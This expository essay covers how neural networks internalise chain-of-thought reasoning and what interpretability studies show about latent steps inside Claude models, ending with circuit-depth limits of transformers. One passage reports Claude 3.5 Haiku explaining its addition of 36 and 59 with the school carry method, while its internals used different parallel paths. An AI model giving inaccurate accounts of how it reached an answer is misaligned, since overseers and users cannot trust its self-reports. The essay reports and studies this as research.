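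The chess network is best known for its Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2299. It solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but did clearly worse in tournament play, perhaps because a single bad move can spoil a long game.

Some of the network's weaknesses come from information missing from its training data. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input describes only the current board. It therefore can't detect when an apparently winning move would repeat a position for the third time, and Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround.

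The labels also left out how to finish a won game. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the data recorded a 100% chance of winning, but not the sequence of moves or its length. A network that learned these labels perfectly would rate a mate in two the same as a mate in twenty, so it could keep choosing winning moves without getting closer to checkmate.

### Removing a chain of thought

In language models, the slow process to compress is usually a chain of thought. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a network to predict, from the question alone, the activations of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. This worked for multiplying two four-digit numbers (97% correct) but not for two five-digit numbers (10%).

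Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked much better. They first trained a model to write its steps, then gradually deleted the steps from the training examples. For 12 × 34, the steps are the partial products 48 and 360. The model writes all numbers backwards because that makes the carries easier, so its chain of thought is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and its answer is "8 0 4". The next stage of training leaves out the first 8, so the model has to begin with the 4, and the stage after that leaves out the 4 too. After six deletions, the model has to write the answer directly after the question.

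In symbols, for a question x, steps z₁ to z_m and an answer y, each stage minimises

−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

where s, the number of deleted tokens, rises from 0 to m. At each stage the model can already do nearly everything the new examples require, and has to absorb only a little more computation into its forward passes.

The training was sensitive to how tokens were deleted. Deleting eight per pass through the data worked, but deleting sixteen did not. Deleting from the end of the chain instead of the beginning gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because a network can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, while the late steps depend on the early ones and have few positions left.

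The experiment used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. When it wrote out the steps, the model got every test product right, from four-digit to nine-digit numbers. When trained on answers alone, it scored 29% on four-digit numbers, 1% on five-digit numbers and 0% on seven- and nine-digit numbers. After training in which the steps were gradually deleted, it scored 100%, 95%, 95% and 99% on the same four lengths without writing any steps. For nine-digit numbers, this saved 246 tokens and made the model 11 times faster. The model can't have memorised the products, because there are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers and it trained on only 808,000 examples.

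On eleven-digit numbers, the network still needed part of the chain. With only some steps removed, it was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as with the full chain, but its accuracy fell to zero when the last steps were removed.

The method worked less well on word problems than on multiplication. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 38% when trained on answers alone, and 51% after gradual deletion of the steps. The method kept a little under half of what the steps had added. For Phi-3 3.8B the scores were 74%, 28% and 31%, so almost all the benefit disappeared. Deng and colleagues describe their method as effective on larger models, which seems generous given the Phi-3 result. All these models are now old and small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models do without writing steps.

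System 2 distillation, another method from 2024, removes the steps all at once and doesn't need known correct answers. A model answers each question several times by a slow method that writes intermediate text. A program keeps the majority answer, or drops the question if there isn't one, and the same model then learns to give that answer directly. For some tasks, the program instead checks that the answer stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as reordering the options.

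Its developers tried this on Llama 2 70B with four slow methods. One of them judged which of two chatbot replies was better by breaking the judgment into parts and merging the results. The distilled model, trained only on the final verdicts, agreed with the reference verdicts more often than its slow teacher did in all eight subject categories. For replies about mathematics, the distilled model agreed 77% of the time, its teacher 62% and the original model 60%. A distilled model can outperform its teacher if the filter removes the teacher's less dependable answers. But the filter can't remove a mistake that the teacher makes every time, so the distilled model will learn that mistake too.

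Distillation failed on mathematical problems that needed a chain of thought, but Deng and colleagues' method trained a network to do nine-digit multiplication without writing out the steps. Such multiplication is also hard, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that multiplication has the same layout every time, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of steps.

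### What replaces the steps

By 2025 much of the research had moved to methods that keep a chain but hold it in activations instead of words. Some of these methods, such as *SIM-CoT* (2025), use a training signal for each latent step. Work on removing the chain altogether has become more theoretical and focuses on what a network learns to do in place of the missing steps.

Tsilivis and colleagues studied this with counters. A counter modulo 7 starts at some number, adds each input in turn, and subtracts 7 whenever the total reaches 7 or more. Starting from 0, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 take it to 3, then 1, then 0. The network receives 15 to 25 inputs and has to output the counter's final value. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starting points and counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 95%.

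Training on final states alone failed, but training with every intermediate state written out succeeded, and the resulting networks also worked on inputs whose sum was unusually high or low. Gradually deleting the intermediate steps often produced networks that answered immediately and correctly on the familiar mix of inputs, but far fewer of them worked on unusual sums. In two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues show in detail, accuracy on unusual sums fell as more tokens were removed from the chain. Lin and colleagues (2025) had found a similar weakness when language models internalised arithmetic.

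Networks with four layers learned to skip up to 25 steps, so they weren't carrying out one written step per layer. Some networks with a single layer succeeded on simpler counters. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper. This suggests that the network combines many inputs at once instead of running through the states in order.

A simple way to skip the steps is to add up all the inputs and take the remainder once: 3 + 5 + 6 = 14, which leaves 0. This works if the network has learned the remainder of every possible sum. But with 25 random inputs from 0 to 6, the sum nearly always lies between 45 and 105, so a network would hardly ever train on a sum of 20 or 140. Written steps avoid this problem because each one adds two small numbers, and every possible pair comes up often in training. Tsilivis and colleagues propose much the same explanation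 as a hypothesis.

### A proof for one problem

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradual deletion can work almost perfectly on a problem called k-parity. The input is n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network isn't told which k. A rule that uses all but one of the right numbers does no better than chance, so training on questions and answers gives almost no information about how to adjust the network's weights. Earlier work had shown that standard training methods can't learn the task from answers alone if the number of examples and training steps grows only polynomially with n.

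The chain of thought multiplies the secret numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, until only the answer is left. With k = 16 secret numbers, this takes four levels of eight, four, two and one products. Huang and colleagues delete one level at a time, which takes log₂ k stages, or four here. Deleting one product at a time would take 15 stages. The network has one layer for each level.

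Their theorem covers training in stages, each with a new batch of examples whose size grows at least as fast as n^(2+ε) for some ε > 0. For large enough n, the trained network's largest error on a test batch is at most exp(−c₂ · n^(ε/16)) with probability at least 1 − exp(−c₁ · n^(ε/2)), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The network answers in one forward pass, and each stage of training adjusts the parameters only once.

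The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The secret set must be a fixed fraction of the input, and its size must be a power of two. Training changes only the attention weights, which determine the positions each layer reads from. The designers fix everything else, including a function that turns the average of two numbers into their product (an average of 0 gives −1, and an average of 1 or −1 gives +1). They also decide in advance which layer computes which level of the tree, and round the attention weights to whole numbers after every adjustment so that errors don't build up. The network therefore has to learn which numbers to multiply, but not how to multiply them or how to organise the work.

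In an experiment with n = 30 and k = 16, a simplified four-layer network reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new inputs. For each product, the relevant layer read from exactly the two numbers it needed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary chain of thought has no such tree showing which steps to delete together.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result with a very different outcome. Their one-layer network takes 0s and 1s as inputs and determines whether the number of 1s among the secret inputs is odd. It first learns to write a running parity after each secret input. By the end of training, it no longer writes these parities. It adds up the secret inputs in a single sum and applies a fixed function that gives 0 for even totals and 1 for odd ones, and its answer is correct for every possible input.

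### What the student inherits

In both proofs, the final answer depends on the right premises, because it changes when any secret input changes and stays the same when any other input does. The first network still computes the intermediate products as latent steps, while the second computes a sum instead. So a student can lose its teacher's steps and still draw conclusions that depend on the premises as the teacher's do. The counters show that it can also lose some of that dependence without any sign of it on familiar cases.

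A tester can look for this dependence by changing one premise at a time. In the experiment with 30 numbers, changing any of the 16 secret ones should reverse the answer, and changing any of the other 14 should not. If 47 × 83 becomes 48 × 83, the answer should go up by 83. In a word problem, a new price should change the total by the right amount, but a new name for the shopper should not change it. The tester also has to make such changes to unfamiliar inputs. Adding 1 to an input should move a counter on by one state whether the sum is 20 or 75.

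A harder test would change a premise the question doesn't state. A trainer could take a model that can both write out a multiplication and answer directly, and teach it, using only written-out examples, an invented arithmetic in which 7 × 8 is 54. The trainer would then ask for direct answers in that arithmetic. If exactly the products that use 7 × 8 changed, and by the right amounts, the direct answers would depend on the same stored fact as the written-out ones. If the direct answers didn't change, the model would have two separate skills that happened to agree. A chess search program passes the equivalent test, because changing the rules in its code immediately changes how it chooses moves.

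Researchers can also look for latent steps directly. Bai and colleagues did this in a network that multiplies, and found stored products of digits. Researchers can then check whether altering a latent step changes the answer.

### Borrowed justification

One argument for trusting a network's fast answer is that the network was trained on derivations. Someone who proved a theorem last year and remembers it today doesn't need to prove it again. Readers can likewise rely on a printed multiplication table if each entry was calculated separately.

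By contrast, when the network multiplies two nine-digit numbers that were not in its training data, its answer cannot rest on an earlier derivation of that product, because the derivations in training were for other numbers.

A network's fast answers depend on its training derivations as a whole, because different derivations would have produced a different network. A defender of inheritance could cite this dependence, but it also holds for networks that get the answers wrong. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small twice on nine-digit multiplication, changing only the random seed. After all the steps had been removed, one run could do the task and the other could not. Both had trained on the same correct derivations, so that history can't be what makes an answer trustworthy.

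A network can also be reliable without first learning from written steps. Deng and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2 Small was trained on a mixture of shorter and longer multiplication problems, and learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without any written steps.

Strict internalisation means that the fast system provably gives the same output as the slow one on every input. Anyone who accepts the slow procedure then has to accept the fast answer, but the justification comes from the proof that the two agree. Such proofs exist for parity in specially designed networks, but Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that their own trained counters do not meet the strict definition.

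For ordinary networks, the derivations explain how the network became good at the task, and they may make it possible to learn the task at all. But the reason to believe a new answer is still the network's record on similar cases, as with the network that outputs 3,901.

Derivations are more useful if the model can still produce them. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of chains of every length, with a hint that set how much to write. The same network could then answer at once or write out every state, and writing out the states improved its results on unusual sums. Networks trained by gradual deletion could no longer write them out. A user who doubts a fast answer from the mixture-trained network can ask for the full chain and check it line by line. This gives evidence for or against that particular answer, which the derivations used in training cannot provide.

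## What a network computes within one forward pass

When a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it could have reached the word in several ways. It may have stored the whole answer, since Dallas and Austin often occur close together in text. It may have applied many narrow rules at once, each adding a little support to some answers, with Austin receiving the most. Or it may have first identified the state as Texas and then used Texas to find the capital, in which case Texas is a latent step. All three produce the same output, so a correct answer can't show which one occurred.

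### Reading a representation and changing it

The simplest way to look inside a network is with a probe, the small classifier that Hong and colleagues used. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain probes using the example of grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are" rather than "is", because the subject is the plural "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". Researchers collect activations from many sentences and train a probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

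Even when a probe can read a property from a network's activations, the network may not use that property. A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the property in the examples. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, tested popular methods of training probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they can't have been detecting truth.

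To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation during a forward pass and see what happens to the output. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Many kinds of damage cause errors, though, so replacing the information is more informative than erasing it. If a researcher changes only "plural" to "singular", a model that uses the representation should write "is" instead of "are", and random damage would rarely produce exactly that change.

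Even a successful replacement can be misleading, because the researcher may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range, or the replacement may already have contained the new answer.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried this on the Dallas question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened which others and drew the result as a graph.

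In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. A shortcut that bypassed Texas also operated, so the model partly retrieved the answer and partly inferred it.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that call for a capital, it wrote words that weren't capitals. They then ran the same question about Oakland and replaced the Texas features in the Dallas question with the California features from the Oakland one. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must have used the state represented in its activations to find the capital.

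The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to insert those features more strongly.

### The same test on newer models

One prompt is a thin basis for a general claim. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran the test on 50 two-step questions and three newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. For each layer ℓ, it starts from an average:

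J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation, a program computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ) )

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation tends to make the model write, now or later. The averaging matters because a concept may favour one word in a particular sentence for incidental reasons, and these mostly cancel out over many texts.

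One question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over the 50 questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for each of the other two models.

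Gurnee and colleagues considered whether the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", so that swapping it for "ant" changes the answer directly. If so, that swap should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, the animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number.

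Where the swap failed, the model may have retrieved the answer directly, or the swap may have missed its target, because the lens only has directions for concepts that a single token can name. So the 70% is best read as a rough minimum for these questions. The questions were about well-known facts, so it doesn't follow that the models can combine any two facts they have learned.

### Facts that never appeared together

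Training text often mentions Dallas, Texas and Austin together, so a model could name the capital of the state containing Dallas by association alone. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude questions that could be answered this way. They then measured how often models that knew both facts could combine them without writing out any steps. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the unstated middle term was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Those models are now at least two generations old, but the contrast is still informative because a general procedure for chaining facts shouldn't depend so heavily on what the middle term is.

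Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of the training text. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work, and linked each person to one friend and one enemy. They then trained small GPT-2-style networks on the biographies and asked combined questions, such as when a person's friend was born. A network that answered 97% of the simple questions correctly answered only about 1% of the combined ones. Networks with three and six times as many parameters did no better.

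Next they divided the people into two groups of 50,000, with each person's friends and enemies in the same group as that person. For the first group, they added combined facts to the training text, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". After further training on questions about three-quarters of this group, the best network correctly answered 76% of combined questions about the remaining quarter. The training text contained only separate facts about the second group, and no network scored above 2% on combined questions about them.

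When the added text contained only sentences that named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"), accuracy was 2% even in the first group. Sentences that left the name out worked much better.

Some of the added text also made the network forget the separate facts, and in one version it answered only 40% of simple questions about the second group. But forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because even when the network answered both simple questions correctly for the second group, it never answered the combined question correctly.

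Karmim and colleagues conclude that a network can combine facts about someone in one pass only if its training text already included combined facts about that person. Even the 76% may overstate what the network learned, because the added text stated combined facts about the whole first group, including the people kept back for testing. The network could therefore have recalled many answers without going through the friend. No version could handle a chain of three facts, and the added text contained no such chains. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the network learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

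These results are consistent with the swaps in Claude. A model trained on text that mentions Texas in thousands of contexts can have a representation of Texas that many later computations use, whereas the invented people appeared in only a few stock sentences. Earlier work that Karmim and colleagues cite suggests that failures happen because information about the middle term doesn't travel far enough through the network. Nobody outside the companies can run the matching experiment on a large commercial model, because the companies don't disclose the training text. It is also unknown whether related facts that occur near each other in ordinary long documents would have the same effect as the added sentences.

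### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku ran two computations in parallel to complete "36+59=". One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

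The last-digit path looks up the answer in a small table, much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 is 15. Neither path carries the 1, but the rough estimate serves the same purpose by ruling out 85, the answer without the carry.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a list of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication, since 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A memorised citation would not change in that way, so the model was adding here too.

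Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for this longer prompt showed the same parallel paths as before, so the model had described the method taught in schools, not the one it had used. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through gradual adjustment of its parameters, and nothing forces the two to agree.

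Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this mismatch to well-documented cases of people inventing explanations of their own behaviour. The model's reply was still a correct derivation of 95 that anyone can check, so it can support the answer even though it doesn't explain where the answer came from.

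In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that a small share of the neurons in several open language models accounted for most of the models' success in arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and made the matching answers more likely. None of these neurons could solve a problem alone, but their combined effect usually favoured the right answer.

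Language models can do arithmetic in steps as well as by adding up rough clues. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, its features for 4 + 5 pushed it to write 9, but when the prompt contained a further operation, they also passed the 9 on to the multiplication.

Gurnee and colleagues saw a longer sequence in Opus 4.5 when they gave it "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 78%, and 49 only in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that each number mattered at the depth where it appeared. This is the clearest case of a commercial model going through the steps of a written calculation in order without writing them. Each step might still consist of parallel rules and lookups, as in the addition of 36 and 59.

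### Boards, future moves and rhymes

Games offer a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what the network should represent. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could still use probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When researchers changed the activations so that one square appeared to hold a piece of the other colour, the network's next moves were legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

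Othello-GPT became the standard example of a network with an internal model of its world. Later studies, which Millière and Buckner also review, suggest that it computes the state of the board with many independent local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. A network can represent the board and still compute it this way, but the representation can then be correct in most games and wrong in an unusual one. There is also no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to simulate future moves.

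There is evidence that a chess-playing network can look ahead within one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, run without its usual search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, activations on the squares of later moves had an unusually strong effect on the network's choice of first move. Some parts of the network passed information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

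The interventions are evidence that the network uses this information as well as containing it. Still, the researchers selected positions where looking ahead helps, and following one good line for a few moves is much less than AlphaZero's tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network may also look ahead a little in its layers, but nobody has shown this.

Language models can also prepare for words they will write later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that suited "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted a word they chose at the line break, and the model ended its line with that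 word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because their tool missed it.

Newer models also plan rhymes ahead. Sonnet 4.5 planned to end a line on "fight" to rhyme with "night". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line changed from "Prepared to face the coming fight" to one that ended in "morning light". The adjective also changed to lead up to the new rhyme.

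### Rules that work for any content

A latent step can still depend on its subject matter, as the invented biographies suggest. A procedure that works the same way whatever the subject matter would be stronger evidence of structure. Wu and colleagues (2025) found one in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that they trained to follow variables through short programs. For example, a program might contain the lines a = 7, b = a, d = 4 and c = b. To find the value of c, the network has to trace c to b, b to a, and a to 7, and ignore d.

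According to Millière and Buckner, interventions showed that the network follows such chains step by step, with specialised components that pass information between positions in the text. The mechanism depends on the program's layout, not on which letters or numbers it contains. Early in training, the network relied on shallow rules tied to particular content, and the general mechanism developed later. But Wu and colleagues trained the network only on this task, with examples that all required the same procedure. Their result shows that a transformer can learn a general rule from examples, but not how often a model trained on ordinary text does so.

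Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at syllogisms in language models trained on text, and their results are more mixed. Consider the argument that all birds can fly, penguins are birds, and therefore penguins can fly. The conclusion follows from the premises, although it is false because the first premise is. As Millière and Buckner summarise the work, language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms that doesn't depend on the subject matter. Other parts of the model, which hold knowledge about the world, can override it when logic and belief conflict. Finding a general circuit in a model therefore doesn't establish that the circuit determines its answers. (Whether such a circuit performs inference in the logician's sense depends on the account of reasoning one accepts.)

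Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a more everyday example of separable parts. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that they could change the operation, the word or the language independently. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. They had to insert the new features at about four to six times their normal strength, so the parts may be less neatly interchangeable than the result suggests.

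Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many different operations can use the same representation. They took prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens, so the model may represent small numbers elsewhere or in a form the lens can't detect.

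### When a model uses a latent step

A model can use a concept present in its activations for one task but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often for all these tasks, so reading the activations alone would have wrongly suggested that the model used the concept in all of them.

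In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking each line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the information in both cases, but it represents the count in a form it can report or calculate with only when the task requires it.

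Gurnee and colleagues describe the first kind of processing as automatic and the second as flexible. They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging the sentiment of a text hardly changed. Performance on grade-school mathematics fell much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps.

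The distinction is partly a matter of definition, because Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic if it doesn't depend on these directions. They also say they can't predict which kind of processing a new task will use. But the experiments do show that the same model uses representations of intermediate concepts to answer some questions and not others. It would therefore be wrong to say that language models only look things up, or that they always work things out.

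The same work suggests that only a small part of what a probe detects affects the network's answer. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe for the unstated middle term without using the lens, then split it into the part that the lens directions could express and the remainder. The first part usually made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions, swapping the remainder succeeded in only 6% of trials.

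### How far the findings extend

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. These cases prove that the mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Their substitute model also leaves out how the original decides which positions to read from, and an important interaction in the question about opposites took place in that step. The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, which may mean that nothing reportable is there or that the lens can't read it. It also lists concepts without showing how the model relates them, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is the animal and which is the answer.

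Anthropic's researchers did the most important experiments on the company's own models, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who contributed to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, reproduced some of the 2026 findings on a model with publicly available weights. This makes those findings less likely to be specific to Claude. None of the models in these experiments is among the newest, and larger models may carry out longer sequences of steps in one pass, up to the limit set by their number of layers.

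The evidence for latent steps is strongest for two-step questions about familiar facts, where replacing the middle term changed the answer in all four Claude models tested. There is good evidence of ordered steps in arithmetic in one of those models, Opus 4.5, but it comes from very few examples. There is also evidence of looking ahead in chess and tracking variables in networks trained for those tasks. Networks also use lookup and local rules, and often build their steps from them. Nobody has demonstrated that a model can generally combine any two facts it knows in one pass. In controlled experiments with invented people, every version of the network failed at this, which is evidence against such a general ability, at least in small models.

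## What written steps add

Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one forward pass, with 21, 42 and 49 appearing at successively deeper layers. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of these steps in one pass. Writing the steps down avoids that limit, because once a model has written 21, the next forward pass has 21 in its input and can use all its layers for the remaining steps.

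### Serial depth

Someone who adds eight numbers alone makes seven additions, and each one needs the previous total. Four people could finish in three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. They still make seven additions, but the longest sequence of dependent additions falls from seven to three.

Computer scientists measure this with circuits. A circuit is a plan for a calculation, made of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes its inputs from the question or from other gates, and there are no loops. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit depth of a function is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes it, which is roughly how long the calculation would take with unlimited processors. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could replace any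 long calculation. A forward pass is a very wide circuit of limited depth.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out 1,024 shuffles. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so each shuffle is one of 120 permutations. The task is to work out where each cup ends up.

A written chain deals with one shuffle at a time. It records the order of the cups after the first shuffle, uses that to find the order after the second, and so on, for a total of 1,024 easy steps. Another method combines the shuffles in pairs. The first two shuffles together have the same effect as some single shuffle, and so do the third and fourth, so one round reduces the list to 512 shuffles. The next round reduces it to 256, and after ten rounds a single shuffle is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Pairing takes about as many operations as the chain, but its depth is 10 instead of 1,024.

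Some tasks need fewer than ten rounds. A counter modulo 7 needs only one sum and one remainder, however long the list, because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The order of the cup swaps does, because swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives a different row from making those swaps in the opposite order.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out how far a transformer can reduce the depth of such tasks. They studied finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states that change state with each input:

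q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after t inputs, σ_t is the latest input, and δ is a fixed table that gives the next state. For the cups, the states are the 120 orders. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it has far fewer than T layers and gives the right states for every possible list of T inputs. This is stricter than the ordinary sense, in which a shortcut need only work on familiar cases.

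"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can always simulate T steps of a finite automaton with a depth proportional to log T, by combining the steps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the depth doesn't have to grow with T. The proof uses a theorem from algebra that breaks an automaton down into counters and simple memory units, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. This class includes tracking the order of four cups as they are swapped, but not five.

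The result for five cups depends on an unproved assumption about two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at any input length, if their size grows only polynomially and their gates can count how many of their inputs are on. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most experts believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can track five cups through lists of every length.

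### How much a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many written steps a transformer needs to get past this limit. For an input of length n and t(n) written steps, they proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) steps. The left term is the set that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps, and the right term is the set it can solve with t(n) + log n units of memory. A Turing machine can also solve every problem in the middle set in about t(n)² + n² steps, which gives a second upper bound. In the proof of the left side, the transformer carries out one step of the Turing machine for each token it writes, reconstructing the machine's memory from the earlier tokens.

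| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Whether a list contains an odd number of 1s |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable in logarithmic memory | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | Every finite automaton, and perhaps more | The five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

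The first row comes from earlier work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 overview, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The gain in the third row depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and the gain in the last row depends on similar assumptions about larger complexity classes.

The positive results also assume an idealised network whose attention averages exactly over the positions it selects, and which uses slightly modified normalisation (the rescaling of activations between layers). The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions. All the results concern what some setting of the parameters could do, so they don't guarantee that training would find that setting.

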